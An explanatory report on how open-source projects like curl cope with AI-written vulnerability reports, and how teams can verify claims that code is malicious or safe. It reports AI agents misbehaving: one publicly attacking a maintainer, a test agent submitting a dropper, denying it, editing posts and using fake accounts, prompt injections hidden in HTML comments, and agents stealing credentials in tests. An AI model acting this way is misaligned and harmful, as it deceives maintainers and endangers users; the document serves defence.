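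Koi does not know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner. Koi's own scanner looks for text of this kind and flagged the package because of it. Such a blunt message is easy to detect for any tool that searches for it, much as the crude descriptions in Alexopoulos and colleagues' tests sometimes backfired.

The package's long stay on npm did not depend on the message. An OpenSSF project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, nearly two years before Koi's discovery. Vulnerability databases listed that version but not the later ones, and npm removed none of them. The package had been downloaded nearly 17,000 times.

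## How do unreliable claims affect maintainers, and what have projects changed?

An AI model can write a plausible vulnerability report in minutes, but maintainers may need hours to disprove it. They have to find the code, work out whether an attacker could reach it, check the documented guarantees and try to reproduce the problem. Failing to reproduce it doesn't prove the report wrong, since they may not have found the right conditions. They can't ignore these reports, because a few describe real flaws and look much like the false ones.

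The fullest public account of this work comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, regularly publishes how many reports the project gets and how many turn out to be true.

### What a false alarm costs

In the week before 20 December 2025, curl received twelve reports through the HackerOne platform and confirmed none of them. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week, December 20, 2025*, "It feels like I've done nothing else this week." Some good reports also arrived that week, partly by email. The following week, curl received nine more, one of them real. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Daniel's week, December 27, 2025* that some took a long time to debunk and that one was 736 lines long. A reporter using an AI model can make a report longer with no extra effort,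 but someone still has to read it.

Before 2025, more than 15 per cent of reports to curl described real vulnerabilities, so the team read six or seven for each one it confirmed. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent, which meant reading more than 20. If a report takes two hours to assess, the assessment time per confirmed vulnerability rose from about 13 hours to more than 40.

Other projects have a similar load. Matteo Collina, who helps maintain Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser, triages 20 to 40 reports a week. *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, attributes almost all of them to AI. Even at 15 minutes each, the reports take five to ten hours a week.

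Honest reporters wait longer as a result. When curl received three or four reports a week, someone on its seven-person security team usually replied within an hour, according to Stenberg. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the team would accept no reports in July 2026, so a researcher who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait until 3 August to report it. Some reporters may stop reporting altogether. Shubham Shah, the researcher who complained about slow reviews, told Help Net Security that he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to certain programmes he had helped for a decade. He said they no longer seemed able to tell him from someone with no credibility.

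Policies against bad reports may also discourage honest newcomers. In January 2026, curl's stated policy was to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated material). Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters, often using pseudonyms, and a beginner who misreads the code in good faith can look much like someone pasting in a chatbot's answer. Demir already feared that he had accused a stranger unfairly, and the prospect of ridicule would have given him another reason to keep quiet.

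False reports also wear maintainers out. Stenberg said those of 2025 took a serious mental toll, and he had begun to doubt reporters' motives. Some reporters argued at length that their finding was critical but would not help fix it.

After the matplotlib maintainer turned down a contribution from the AI agent MJ Rathbun, the agent published an attack on him. The dispute did not involve a security report. But closing a request is normally the easiest option for an overloaded maintainer, and it becomes much harder if the next agent may respond by publicly attacking the maintainer.

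### curl ends its bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying bug bounties for vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the programme began to decline in the second half of 2024 and declined much more steeply in 2025, as large numbers of invented reports arrived. Reports that weren't obviously machine-made also got worse. He suspected that AI had misled the people who sent those too, and that they hid it better.

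Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub's private form at the same time. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to make things up. The Swedish electronics news site Elektroniktidningen reports in *cURL removes bug bounties* that Joshua Rogers, known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending the bounty was a great idea.

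Bounties can't fully explain the increase in reports to curl, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's report volume rose sharply while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg said he didn't know why curl fared worse.

The number of reports dropped in the first weeks without a bounty, but Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, February 12, 2026*, had already seen slop in the new inbox. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake. The project wanted to publish every report once it had dealt with it, including the false ones, clearly marked as invalid, but GitHub's system didn't allow that. Outsiders can't catch a wrongly dismissed vulnerability if they never see the report. GitHub also had no labels for counting slop and no way for the team to discuss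 a reporter privately within the report. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### Junk gives way to real reports

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by 22 April slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help. In an informal poll on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, though people with nothing to report may not have answered.

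curl's numbers alone can't show whether ending the bounty worked, because the reward, the reporting platform and the AI tools all changed within a few months. Stenberg mainly credits better tools. In comments quoted by Elektroniktidningen, he argued that HackerOne had done basically nothing new and that projects outside HackerOne had seen the same improvement. This is a good argument, because ending curl's bounty could hardly have improved the reports sent to glibc or Vim, whose maintainers backed him up. The bounty's removal may still explain some of the quiet in February.

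The better reports did not ease the workload. In late May Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He spent almost all of his days checking claims, writing patches, tracing when each flaw had entered the code and drafting advisories. He was used to working about 50 hours a week, but his wife now voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He was also worried about his teammates.

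A rough calculation suggests that the number of unproductive reports had not fallen much. At seven reports a week, a 15 per cent confirmation rate gives about one vulnerability. Stenberg later put the share of reports describing an ordinary bug at about 43 per cent for much of 2026, or about three a week. That leaves about three a week that were neither. In part of 2025, curl had received only three or four reports a week in total. The remaining reports in 2026 would include duplicates and honest misreadings, which are less insulting than fabricated ones but still take time.

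In the month without reports, curl's maintainers reviewed neglected pull requests, worked on features and travelled. Curl issues its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organisations that do so require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg told the people in charge that curl would ignore reports anyway, and no such vulnerability came up. When the pause ended, he wrote that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but that he would be surprised if they had. Several other projects took time off too.

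### Five "confirmed" flaws, then forty-five

An AI scan of curl in May found real behaviour in the code but mistook most of it for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its Mythos model, in an earlier version than the one that attacked myNetwork. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of review, the curl team was left with one, which it rated at the lowest severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

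In the Mythos scan of curl, "confirmed" meant that the AI system had checked its own work, which does not help a maintainer who needs an independent opinion. The scan also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found very few false reports among them. He thought the publicity about Mythos had been mostly marketing. But curl was a hard test because other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes in less than a year, so the easier flaws were already gone.

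A security engineer from Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues of varying severity. In *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Later that month, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, a record for the project according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All were of low or medium severity.

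On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic sent the curl team a much more serious report, using the company's new OSS Scanner service. She reported that a malicious server could take over a program while it was uploading a file through curl. The report included a complete, runnable demonstration, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. curl had published only two others of such severity since 2021. A takeover would have required so many conditions that a crash was more likely, but the team still moved its next release forward by two weeks. Maintainers who had decided by then to ignore all reports from AI would have missed the flaw.

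In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what became of them:

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The two rows aren't a fair comparison between tools, because curl had raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability in the meantime. It now rejects flaws that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. More of the 45 might have counted under the earlier standard.

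In one of the four cases in the last column, the scanner reported curl's correct code as a vulnerability and proposed a replacement that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. A false alarm normally wastes a maintainer's afternoon, but this one would have made users less safe if a maintainer had trusted the suggested fix.

The reports curl receives in late 2026 differ from those of a year earlier. Stenberg writes that made-up reports have been practically gone since spring, and he objects to people who tell him to "ignore the slop", because most of what he gets is accurate. AI tools and their users still get the line between a bug and a vulnerability wrong, as he says human reporters always have.

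Since 26 October curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly, on its GitHub issue tracker. The team labels each new report as not yet assessed, then replaces that label with a severity or "NONE". Anyone can argue for a different verdict. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will share the work. But attackers can also read the reports, and have more time to do so before a fix reaches users. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which would increase this risk. Stenberg accepts the risk only for minor flaws. He doubts that people will post serious ones there by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

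### The same flaw, reported again

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has complained about duplicate reports, a problem that better AI tools won't fix. In a note with a test release in May, quoted by Help Net Security, he called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools. He asked reporters to add to the AI's work by reading the documentation and writing a patch. At a conference that month, he said private lists make duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's messages. For this reason, the kernel project treats AI-found bugs as public.

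Willy Tarreau, who wrote that change to the kernel's rules, also maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers. He told colleagues there was little point in keeping a flaw secret if someone else could publish it the next day, according to Elektroniktidningen.

Even when a duplicate report is accurate, someone has to recognise it as a duplicate, which is hard when two AI-written reports describe the same flaw in different words. Repeated reports don't necessarily confirm a flaw either, because unconnected people who ran the same model may all be repeating its mistake.

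### Arguing with "the AI on the other side"

Collina has begun using his own AI agent to answer AI-written reports. The agent runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from his real one, and reads the report from HackerOne. He repeatedly challenges whatever it concludes. Usually the agent ends up writing a long explanation of why the report is wrong, addressed to "the AI on the other side". More rarely, it persuades him that the vulnerability is real. According to Adventures in Nodeland, much of the job is telling an AI that the reported behaviour is outside the software's threat model, and some reporters and their agents keep escalating if he doesn't engage.

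He is now far less willing to accept a report. He writes that he had been too trusting and suffered for it, so he would now "rather push back too hard" than let another false alarm through.

A high threshold for accepting reports is reasonable when most are false, but maintainers will sometimes reject a true one. Suppose that 30 reports arrive each week and 15 per cent are real, as at curl. If triage wrongly rejects one in 20 of the real reports, the project misses about one vulnerability a month. Nobody would notice, because the only record of a rejected report is a closed page with a long, well-written explanation.

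Arguing with an agent could itself lead it to dismiss a real flaw. An agent that has correctly judged a flaw to be real can respond to a challenge with more evidence, or it can give way and write a rebuttal that reads just as well as one based on sound analysis. McMahon also kept rejecting his agent's answers, but that investigation ended when a search turned up the malicious file. Although Collina may well run tests along the way, by his description the process usually ends with a persuasive text.

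The long rebuttal then goes to the reporter. Someone running an agent can have it reply at once, and again the next day. A student with a correct finding but little confidence may read several hundred words of technical argument and conclude that he was mistaken. Pushing back hard can therefore favour persistent reporters, especially those using agents, over accurate ones.

The duplicate reports that maintainers complain about offer some protection. Collina says he usually gets three to five, so if he wrongly rejects a real flaw, someone else's tool may well report it again. He might dismiss the second report faster because he remembers the first, but he would have another chance to catch the flaw. A warning about a malicious pull request may not be repeated. As far as anyone knows, Demir was the only outsider who read the myNetwork change closely.

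Collina also gives a report much more attention once he realises there is a person behind it. Reporters should therefore benefit from writing a few plain sentences of their own, which Stenberg also recommends. But writing that sounds human is a risky signal to rely on. The myNetwork agent sounded human enough to convince Demir, and a person with weak English has an honest reason to let an AI model do the writing.

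### Requiring proof

GitHub now requires people to validate AI-assisted findings before reporting them to its own bug bounty programme. This rule covers flaws in GitHub's products, not in the projects it hosts. According to Help Net Security, a complete report must include a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security. Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, said his team had been inundated with theoretical attacks that did not hold up when examined.

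Such a rule should stop most invented reports, since nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a function that doesn't exist. There were no results to judge the rule by when it was introduced, but curl's experience offers some indirect, mixed evidence. The serious flaw in September came with a demonstration, and the team confirmed it within hours. The 45 reports in November also came with demonstrations, but 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Running a proof of concept can show that a program misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. Stenberg notes that producing a proof of concept used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two", so it is no longer much evidence of the reporter's effort or skill.

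The rule may exclude someone who can see a flaw but can't build an attack. Demir's first comment said that the change contained a dropper but included no demonstration. If he had needed a working proof, he would have had to run malware before anyone took him seriously, and the pull request might have been merged in the meantime. A project can avoid this by requiring proof only for vulnerability reports and letting anyone who suspects malicious code point to the lines.

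### Publishing what doesn't count

An AI scanner can read a project's threat model as well as a person can. GitHub's version of a threat model is a list of ineligible findings. In principle, checking findings against such a document filters out accurate reports about risks the project has already accepted, which requiring proof would not do.

There is little evidence so far that reporters or their tools take account of what projects have documented. curl had documented the behaviour in three of the five Mythos findings, but the scan still labelled them confirmed vulnerabilities. Collina complains that a quick read of the threat model would have spared him many reports. GitHub was receiving findings already on its published list, so it now closes them as "not applicable" and warns that this may lower the reporter's standing on HackerOne. A threat model probably saves more time when a maintainer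 cites it to reject a report than it does by preventing reports.

People who find a problem that nobody foresaw when writing the threat model risk having their reports excluded, especially if an automated filter matches the report to an excluded category. Demir would not have had this trouble, because no project's threat model permits a hidden dropper. An attacker might also try to change the threat model. If scanners treat it as a list of things to ignore, a pull request that adds an exception needs as careful a review as one that changes the code.

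### Judging the reporter

Reputation scores filter out people who repeatedly send bad reports. Shah is in effect asking programmes to make better use of these scores, so that a decade of good work earns a quicker reading. In January, Stenberg wrote that HackerOne's reputation system and settings had not been enough to protect curl, but by March he suspected that the project would eventually need to draw on what other projects knew about a reporter.

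Most of curl's reporters are unknown to the project, so a strict reputation rule would exclude the majority, including people with real findings. The rule would have ranked Demir low, but the accounts arguing against him also had little history, so it wouldn't have helped anyone decide between them. Jia Tan would have passed easily after two years of useful patches to XZ Utils. Penalties for rejected reports may also lead someone with a borderline case to stay silent to protect their score, although the kernel's maintainers say they would rather hear about such cases. A reporter whose true finding is wrongly rejected also loses standing, and maintainers may be less receptive to their next report.

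When curl left GitHub, Stenberg wanted a reporting system that, among other things, limited how often an account could report and how new it could be. These were only features he wanted, so there are no results to assess. An age limit would stop accounts created for a single campaign, and might have kept miraholt31 and Lena Brandt out of the myNetwork thread. It would also block a person who joins GitHub because they have just found something alarming. Nobody has said how old Demir's account was. Determined attackers can get around an age limit by opening accounts early, and agents in AISI's tests reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

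Limiting how often each person can report is gentler, and would not have affected Demir, who had only one warning to give. But it does not stop hundreds of people from sending one report each, which is now most of the problem at curl and on the kernel's list.

People have also suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. One example is an unemployed student who happens to find malware in someone else's project.

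### Shared guidance

An OpenSSF working group on vulnerability disclosure is trying to help projects deal with low-quality AI-generated reports. It plans to collect good practices, write policy templates and help maintainers recognise AI-assisted reports. Help Net Security reported in May that the group was still asking for feedback. The guidance will only help projects that adopt it, but a ready-made policy could spare a two-person project the repeated policy changes that curl made over a year.

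The plan to help maintainers recognise AI-assisted reports already looks dated. Stenberg says that curl received hundreds of reports within a few months and that all of them involved AI to some extent, so a test for AI use would no longer separate good reports from bad ones. A strict test would also have counted against Demir, who consulted Claude before he stood by his warning.

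## How can a team check a claim that code is malicious or safe?

Readers of the myNetwork thread could not tell from the accounts alone that one belonged to a student and the other two to a program. The result of a useful check therefore can't depend on who made the claim. The steps below are ordered roughly from quick and reversible to slow and risky, and a team can stop as soon as one of them settles the claim.

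How much evidence a team needs depends on what it plans to do. If a stranger's pull request for a crash fix includes an unexplained download, a maintainer can reject it without showing that it is malicious. Calling the code safe requires much more evidence, because malware could be anywhere in it.

### Pause, then save a copy

The team should stop the merge or release, including any automatic merging, until someone has looked at the code. For most pull requests, a day's delay does no harm. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff paused all new LiteLLM releases until they had checked the code and tightened the release process. In May 2026, GitHub introduced staged publishing for npm, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login check, so credentials stolen from an automated build aren't enough to release it. Projects have to turn this feature on themselves.

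Users can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything uploaded in the last few days. With a three-day cooldown, the installer on McMahon's laptop would have skipped the malicious LiteLLM release, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. The wait only helps if someone else, such as a researcher who scans new uploads, examines the release in the meantime.

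Delaying a disputed change is a problem when the change is a security fix, and someone could raise a false alarm to cause that delay. PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the cooldown on new releases for security updates by default. A team that pauses a fix should set a deadline for its decision.

Next, someone should save the exact code in dispute and the discussion about it. Git gives each commit an identifier calculated from the code and its history, so anyone who records the identifier can later show which version they judged. A link to the pull request isn't enough, because its contents can change. Gooding (2026), in *UK Cyber Test*, drawing on AISI's technical paper, reports that the myNetwork agent edited its earlier posts as well as replacing its code. GitHub and AISI later removed what the agent had left on the site. A copy of the repository on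 the maintainer's own disk and a saved copy of the thread would have survived these edits and removals.

A team checking a package should record the hash, or checksum, of the file it downloaded, because a version number doesn't identify the exact file. One release can consist of several files, and a project can add more until the release is 14 days old. PyPI now rejects new files after that, according to a July 2026 post on its blog that Willison quotes. Within those two weeks, two people could both check "version 1.82.8" and have looked at different files.

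### Turn the claim into something testable

Maintainers have long asked people who report bugs for the three things the Eclipse Foundation lists: what they did, what happened, and what should have happened instead. The same details help when the report is about malware. For example, a team can restate "this is malicious" as "installing this version downloads a script from an outside address and runs it". It should also be clear what result would prove the restated claim wrong.

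Claims that code is safe need the same checks. The agent's denial that its pull request downloaded or executed anything was easy to test, since a single line that fetches a script would disprove it. Claude Code's explanation of the strange commands on McMahon's laptop could also be tested, and eventually was, by searching for the text of the commands.

A claim can be too narrow. If the maintainer of myNetwork had only asked whether the lines Demir complained about were still there, the agent could have passed the check by replacing them. The claim should cover the whole change, in the version the team has saved. It can usually leave out the author's intent, which nobody can test and which rarely affects the decision.

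### Read the whole change before running any of it

Malware often sits outside the program's main code, in files that run automatically when someone builds, tests or installs it. These include setup.py and .pth files in Python projects, the latter involved in the LiteLLM incident, and the install commands in package.json in JavaScript projects. Workflow files, which control a project's automated builds, deserve the same attention, as do changes to test data and files that the platform collapses because they are long. According to Gooding, one myNetwork payload was a post-install dropper that downloaded another script while making the installation appear successful.

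Someone without much security experience can still look for lines in a change that start another program, contact the network, decode a block of unreadable text, write outside the project's own folder, or check whether the code is running in an automated test. All of these have honest uses, but each should have a reason that fits the purpose of the change.

A new dependency needs its own check because a single added line can bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code. Aniszczyk and colleagues warn that AI models often recommend packages that don't exist, and that they repeat the same invented names consistently enough for attackers to register them and wait for someone to install them.

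A team also has to read the raw text. The prompt injection on the myPhotos page was inside an HTML comment, so GitHub's normal view did not show it, but a coding agent fetching the issue through GitHub's API would have received it. Gooding reports that the injection was addressed to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by name.

A team can easily run a package by accident, because some tools execute setup.py to find out what a package depends on. In another of AISI's test runs, Mythos 5 put malicious package metadata where Dependabot would process it, and the code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's own containers. To inspect a Python release, it is safer to download it from the registry's website and unpack it with an ordinary archive program. This works for a wheel, the usual format for a built Python package, because a wheel is a zip file.

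Reading the code works much better for confirming an attack than for ruling one out. One bad line is enough to reject a change, but a reviewer who finds nothing may have missed something, particularly if the danger depends on code elsewhere in the project. If the change is too long or obscure to read, the maintainer can ask for a smaller one or decline it.

### Compare the package with its source

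A team can check a suspicious release by comparing the package that users download with the source it supposedly came from. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog, presents the LiteLLM attack as an example of what can go wrong when the two differ. To compare them, the team unpacks the package, fetches the source for the same version, and lists every file that differs or exists in only one of them. Most differences will be harmless. If neither the source nor the build instructions account for a file in the package, the team needs to find out why it is there, and quickly if the file runs automatically.

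A team can't tell from a package's manifest alone whether the code is malicious or safe, because whoever builds the package also produces the manifest. Tags on GitHub aren't fully reliable either, since someone with enough access can move a tag to different code. PyPI advises projects to refer to a commit's identifier instead.

After the attack, LiteLLM's team checked its last 20 releases by hand, had an outside firm, Veria Labs, review them, and published a list of verified versions. This is a good model for declaring code safe because the list shows which versions people examined. A user can then store the hash of a verified version's file in a lock file, which lists the exact package files that the installer must match. PyPI notes that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't do this, because it records only names and version numbers.

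A perfect match shows only that the package and the source contain the same code. If the myNetwork maintainer had merged the dropper, both would have contained it and they would still have matched.

### Run it only where there is nothing to steal

A team can often check the claim without running the code. If someone does need to run it, they should use a disposable environment with no network connection and no passwords, keys or personal files. A container, such as Docker, is quick to set up but shares the host machine's kernel. A disposable virtual machine isolates the code better. Neither helps much if the user gives it access to their home folder.

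A Docker container protected the person who tested the myNetwork agent's code. Gooding reports that the agent neither escaped from the container nor obtained any credentials. With the network switched off, the agent could not have connected at all. Its malware would have tried to fetch something and failed, but a failed attempt to contact an unexplained address is also evidence.

Professional tools can get this wrong. In a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's automated scanner, and the package stole credentials that the scanner could access.

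Running a suspicious pull request through a project's normal automated tests is risky because the build system may also hold the credentials for publishing releases. LiteLLM's build system held these credentials in an environment that every step shared. PyPI advises against using GitHub's pull_request_target trigger, which can start a workflow with the project's own privileges when an outsider opens a pull request.

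If nothing bad happens during a test, that is weak evidence that the code is safe. One of the myNetwork payloads was designed to avoid running during automated testing. LiteLLM's malware checked for a Linux file before trying to spread to other servers. Macs don't have that file, so the malware would not have tried to spread from McMahon's laptop. Malware can also stay inactive until a certain date or until a particular user runs it.

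### Try a proof of concept on two versions

A proof of concept for a vulnerability should make the real program misbehave through an interface that people use. CNCF rules out bare unit tests and demonstrations that attack a copy of the code. A unit test exercises one function in isolation, but an attacker normally can't call that function directly, and the code that does call it may already reject the dangerous input.

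The maintainer should run the demonstration on the version that supposedly has the flaw, then on one with the flaw fixed. If no fixed version exists yet, the maintainer can apply the reporter's proposed patch. A demonstration that works on the first version and fails on the second supports the report. If it works on both, either the fix is incomplete or the demonstration is causing the problem by itself. If it works on neither, the maintainer has failed to reproduce the flaw, perhaps because their operating system or settings differ from the reporter's, and should say which they used.

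Even a clean result doesn't show whether the flaw matters. Valsorda quotes William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week and finds that many describe a real defect whose impact on a typical user is unclear. Whether such a defect matters depends on the project's threat model. The reporter's severity rating can't settle this, because the reporter doesn't know how other people use the software. Aniszczyk and colleagues also warn that AI tools tend to exaggerate severity.

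### Count independent reviewers, not accounts

If the maintainer is still unsure, they should next ask someone they knew before the dispute began, using contact details that did not come from the thread. This reviewer should get the saved code and the restated claim, and write down what they find before reading the argument. A project with nobody to ask can try the OpenSSF or CNCF's security group, both of which Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend for expertise.

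A little arithmetic shows why this is worth the trouble when a thread already contains two approvals. Start with the odds that the code is clean, compared with malicious. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the code is clean ÷ chance of seeing it if the code is malicious)

Suppose a specific warning leads the maintainer to think the code is nine times as likely to be malicious as clean, which gives odds of 1 to 9 that it is clean. A competent reviewer approves 90 per cent of clean changes and 18 per cent of malicious ones, so an approval is five times as likely if the code is clean. If two such reviewers work separately and both approve, the odds are multiplied by 5 × 5 = 25. They become 25 to 9, or about a 74 per cent chance that the code is clean.

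An attacker would post comments like Lena Brandt's whatever the code contained, so each one has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9 whether there are two such comments or fifty.

The ratio can drop below 1. On a small project, strangers rarely vouch for someone else's bug fix within minutes. If that happens with one honest fix in 50 but with half of all malicious ones, such a comment has a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 1/25, which would exactly cancel the two good reviews above. Nobody has measured the real frequencies, but a maintainer should be at least a little suspicious of support that arrives just when the author needs it.

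One person can use five accounts to call safe code malware, so several accusations may not be independent. The value of a quoted line of code doesn't depend on who pointed it out, because anyone can open the file and check whether the line is there.

In the example, even two honest reviews leave about one chance in four that the code is malicious, so the maintainer would be unwise to merge it until someone has explained the disputed lines. Knowing a reviewer for a long time doesn't guarantee that they are trustworthy, as the maintainer of XZ Utils discovered with Jia Tan.

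### Tell the registry or platform separately

Registries and platforms can check details that a thread can't show, such as which credentials uploaded a file, and they can remove the file. PyPI has a "Report project as malware" button, and 13 people used it or wrote in during the LiteLLM attack. Reports from researchers on PyPI's trusted list count for more and can trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI used this process soon afterwards to deal with an attack on another package, telnyx.

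Contacting the project through a separate channel matters because an attacker may control the usual one. Someone used a maintainer's hijacked account to close the LiteLLM discussion, and the myNetwork agent emailed the maintainer under invented names. It is safer to contact a project through the address in an older copy of its SECURITY.md file, or a phone number someone already has, than to reply to a message about the dispute.

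Contacting the registry doesn't bring a quick answer. PyPI quarantined telnyx 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, which was slower than it had been with LiteLLM. A package that is still available an hour after someone reported it may therefore well be malicious.

AISI advises companies that use the software to be careful when verifying outside code, and refers them to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for guidance on preparing for more capable AI attackers. AISI also recommends using the NCSC's free Early Warning service and asking suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic security requirements. These measures improve an organisation's general defences, but a maintainer can't use them to decide whether to merge a particular pull request.

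### Using AI for a second opinion

Claude helped Demir stand by his warning, but Claude Code's first answer to McMahon was that an attack was harmless. Such tools are good at reading and searching, so they are worth using, but what they find deserves more attention than their verdicts.

The transcript that FutureSearch published shows how much the choice of question matters. Early on, McMahon asked what had happened and got theories. Later he asked the agent where the malicious file had come from, told it to print the script without running it, and asked, "Where in the litellm files on GitHub can I find this?" To answer that last question, an agent has to name a place or report that there isn't one, rather than offer reassurance, and McMahon could check either answer himself.

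For a pull request, a maintainer could ask an agent to quote exactly, with its file name, every line that starts a program, contacts the network, decodes text or writes outside the project's folder. The agent should also list any files it did not read. Asking "Is this safe?" is less useful, and asking "This is malware, isn't it?" is worse still, because the model may simply agree.

Claims that nothing is wrong need particular care. After finding the malware, McMahon asked whether it had spread to his company's servers. The agent reported that every program started there that day belonged to the company's normal jobs, a specific and useful finding. It then concluded that the servers were "not compromised". That went further than the evidence, because the malware had probably copied the servers' login details and the thieves could have used them later. The agent did recommend replacing those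 login details.

The agent should get the saved code without the thread or the author's description, since reassuring descriptions got vulnerable code past AI reviewers in experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues. The thread can also contain instructions that the maintainer can't see, like the HTML comment on the myPhotos page. Comments in the code can contain planted text too, and software can remove them before the agent reads the code. To read the code, the agent doesn't need passwords, network access or permission to run anything.

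CNCF suggests giving an AI model the vulnerability report and the project's threat model, then asking which parts of the threat model the flaw would compromise, if any. This is meant to filter reports quickly before someone tries to reproduce the flaw. CNCF also advises maintainers to consider which companies they trust with unpublished vulnerabilities. A model that runs on the team's own hardware avoids sharing them with another company, though it may be less capable.

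A second approval from the same model is weaker evidence than an independent one, because both runs share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Suppose a model always approves clean code and wrongly approves malicious code in 20 per cent of cases. One approval then multiplies the odds that the code is clean by 5, and two independent approvals would multiply them by 25. But if the model repeats its mistake 80 per cent of the time, the second approval multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and the two together multiply them by 6.25.

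Starting a new session clears a mistaken theory the agent formed earlier in the conversation, which might have helped McMahon, but the model's training stays the same. A model from another company gives a better second check, though it may have been trained on much of the same public code, and a planted instruction could mislead both. Running a second model is still cheap, and any point where the two disagree is a good place for the maintainer to look.

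### Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Some projects publish evidence with each release so users can check where the release came from. The simplest kind is a digital signature, which shows that someone with access to the project's signing key or identity approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. LiteLLM's founders chose the signing tool Cosign after the attack. Aniszczyk and colleagues point out that a signature helps only if somebody verifies it, and many users never do.

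A signature doesn't prove anything about what the file does. It also doesn't show whether the project's staff or someone with their stolen credentials signed the file, because either signature would be mathematically valid.

A provenance record, also called an attestation, is a signed record of the source and automated workflow that produced a package. PyPI supports these records through Trusted Publishers, which recognises a project's workflow and gives it a temporary password for publishing. Before that, most projects stored a permanent password, which an attacker could steal and use months later. If a project normally supplies a provenance record and a new release has none, users can tell that somebody published it in an unusual way.

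In May 2026, attackers got around this protection at TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools. They exploited a badly configured workflow and planted files in a cache that the build used, then took the short-lived pass from the build machine's memory while the workflow was running. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) counts 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 affected packages once the attack had spread. All of TanStack's malicious files had valid provenance records. The attackers got the keys of anyone who installed one of these packages during a six-minute window, according to Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026).

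SLSA is a set of standards for secure builds. Several reports described the packages as meeting its Level 3, but the build system lacked the isolation that level requires, so SLSA's maintainers argue that the standard did not fail. Their explanation is reasonable, even though they are defending their own work. It doesn't help users much, because they also say that the attackers' records were indistinguishable from genuine ones.

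The case is also relevant to LiteLLM, whose founders plan to run scans and publishing in separate environments. That separation is at least as important as replacing the permanent password with a short-lived pass, which would not have stopped LiteLLM's attackers if the compromised scanner could still reach the publishing step.

With a reproducible build, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can independently rebuild a release and compare hashes. This automates the comparison of package and source, and the result doesn't depend on the project's credentials. The project has to do considerable work first, because ordinary builds include details that vary between builds, such as the current time. Matching hashes also don't rule out a corrupted compiler, since everyone who uses it will get the same corrupted file.

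The three methods would have dealt very differently with the attacks of 2026:

| Check | myNetwork's dropper, if merged | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid if the thieves also had the signing key | Valid |
| Provenance record | Valid and accurate | Missing, if LiteLLM had normally supplied one | Valid |
| Rebuild from public source on a clean machine | Matches | Differs | Probably differs |

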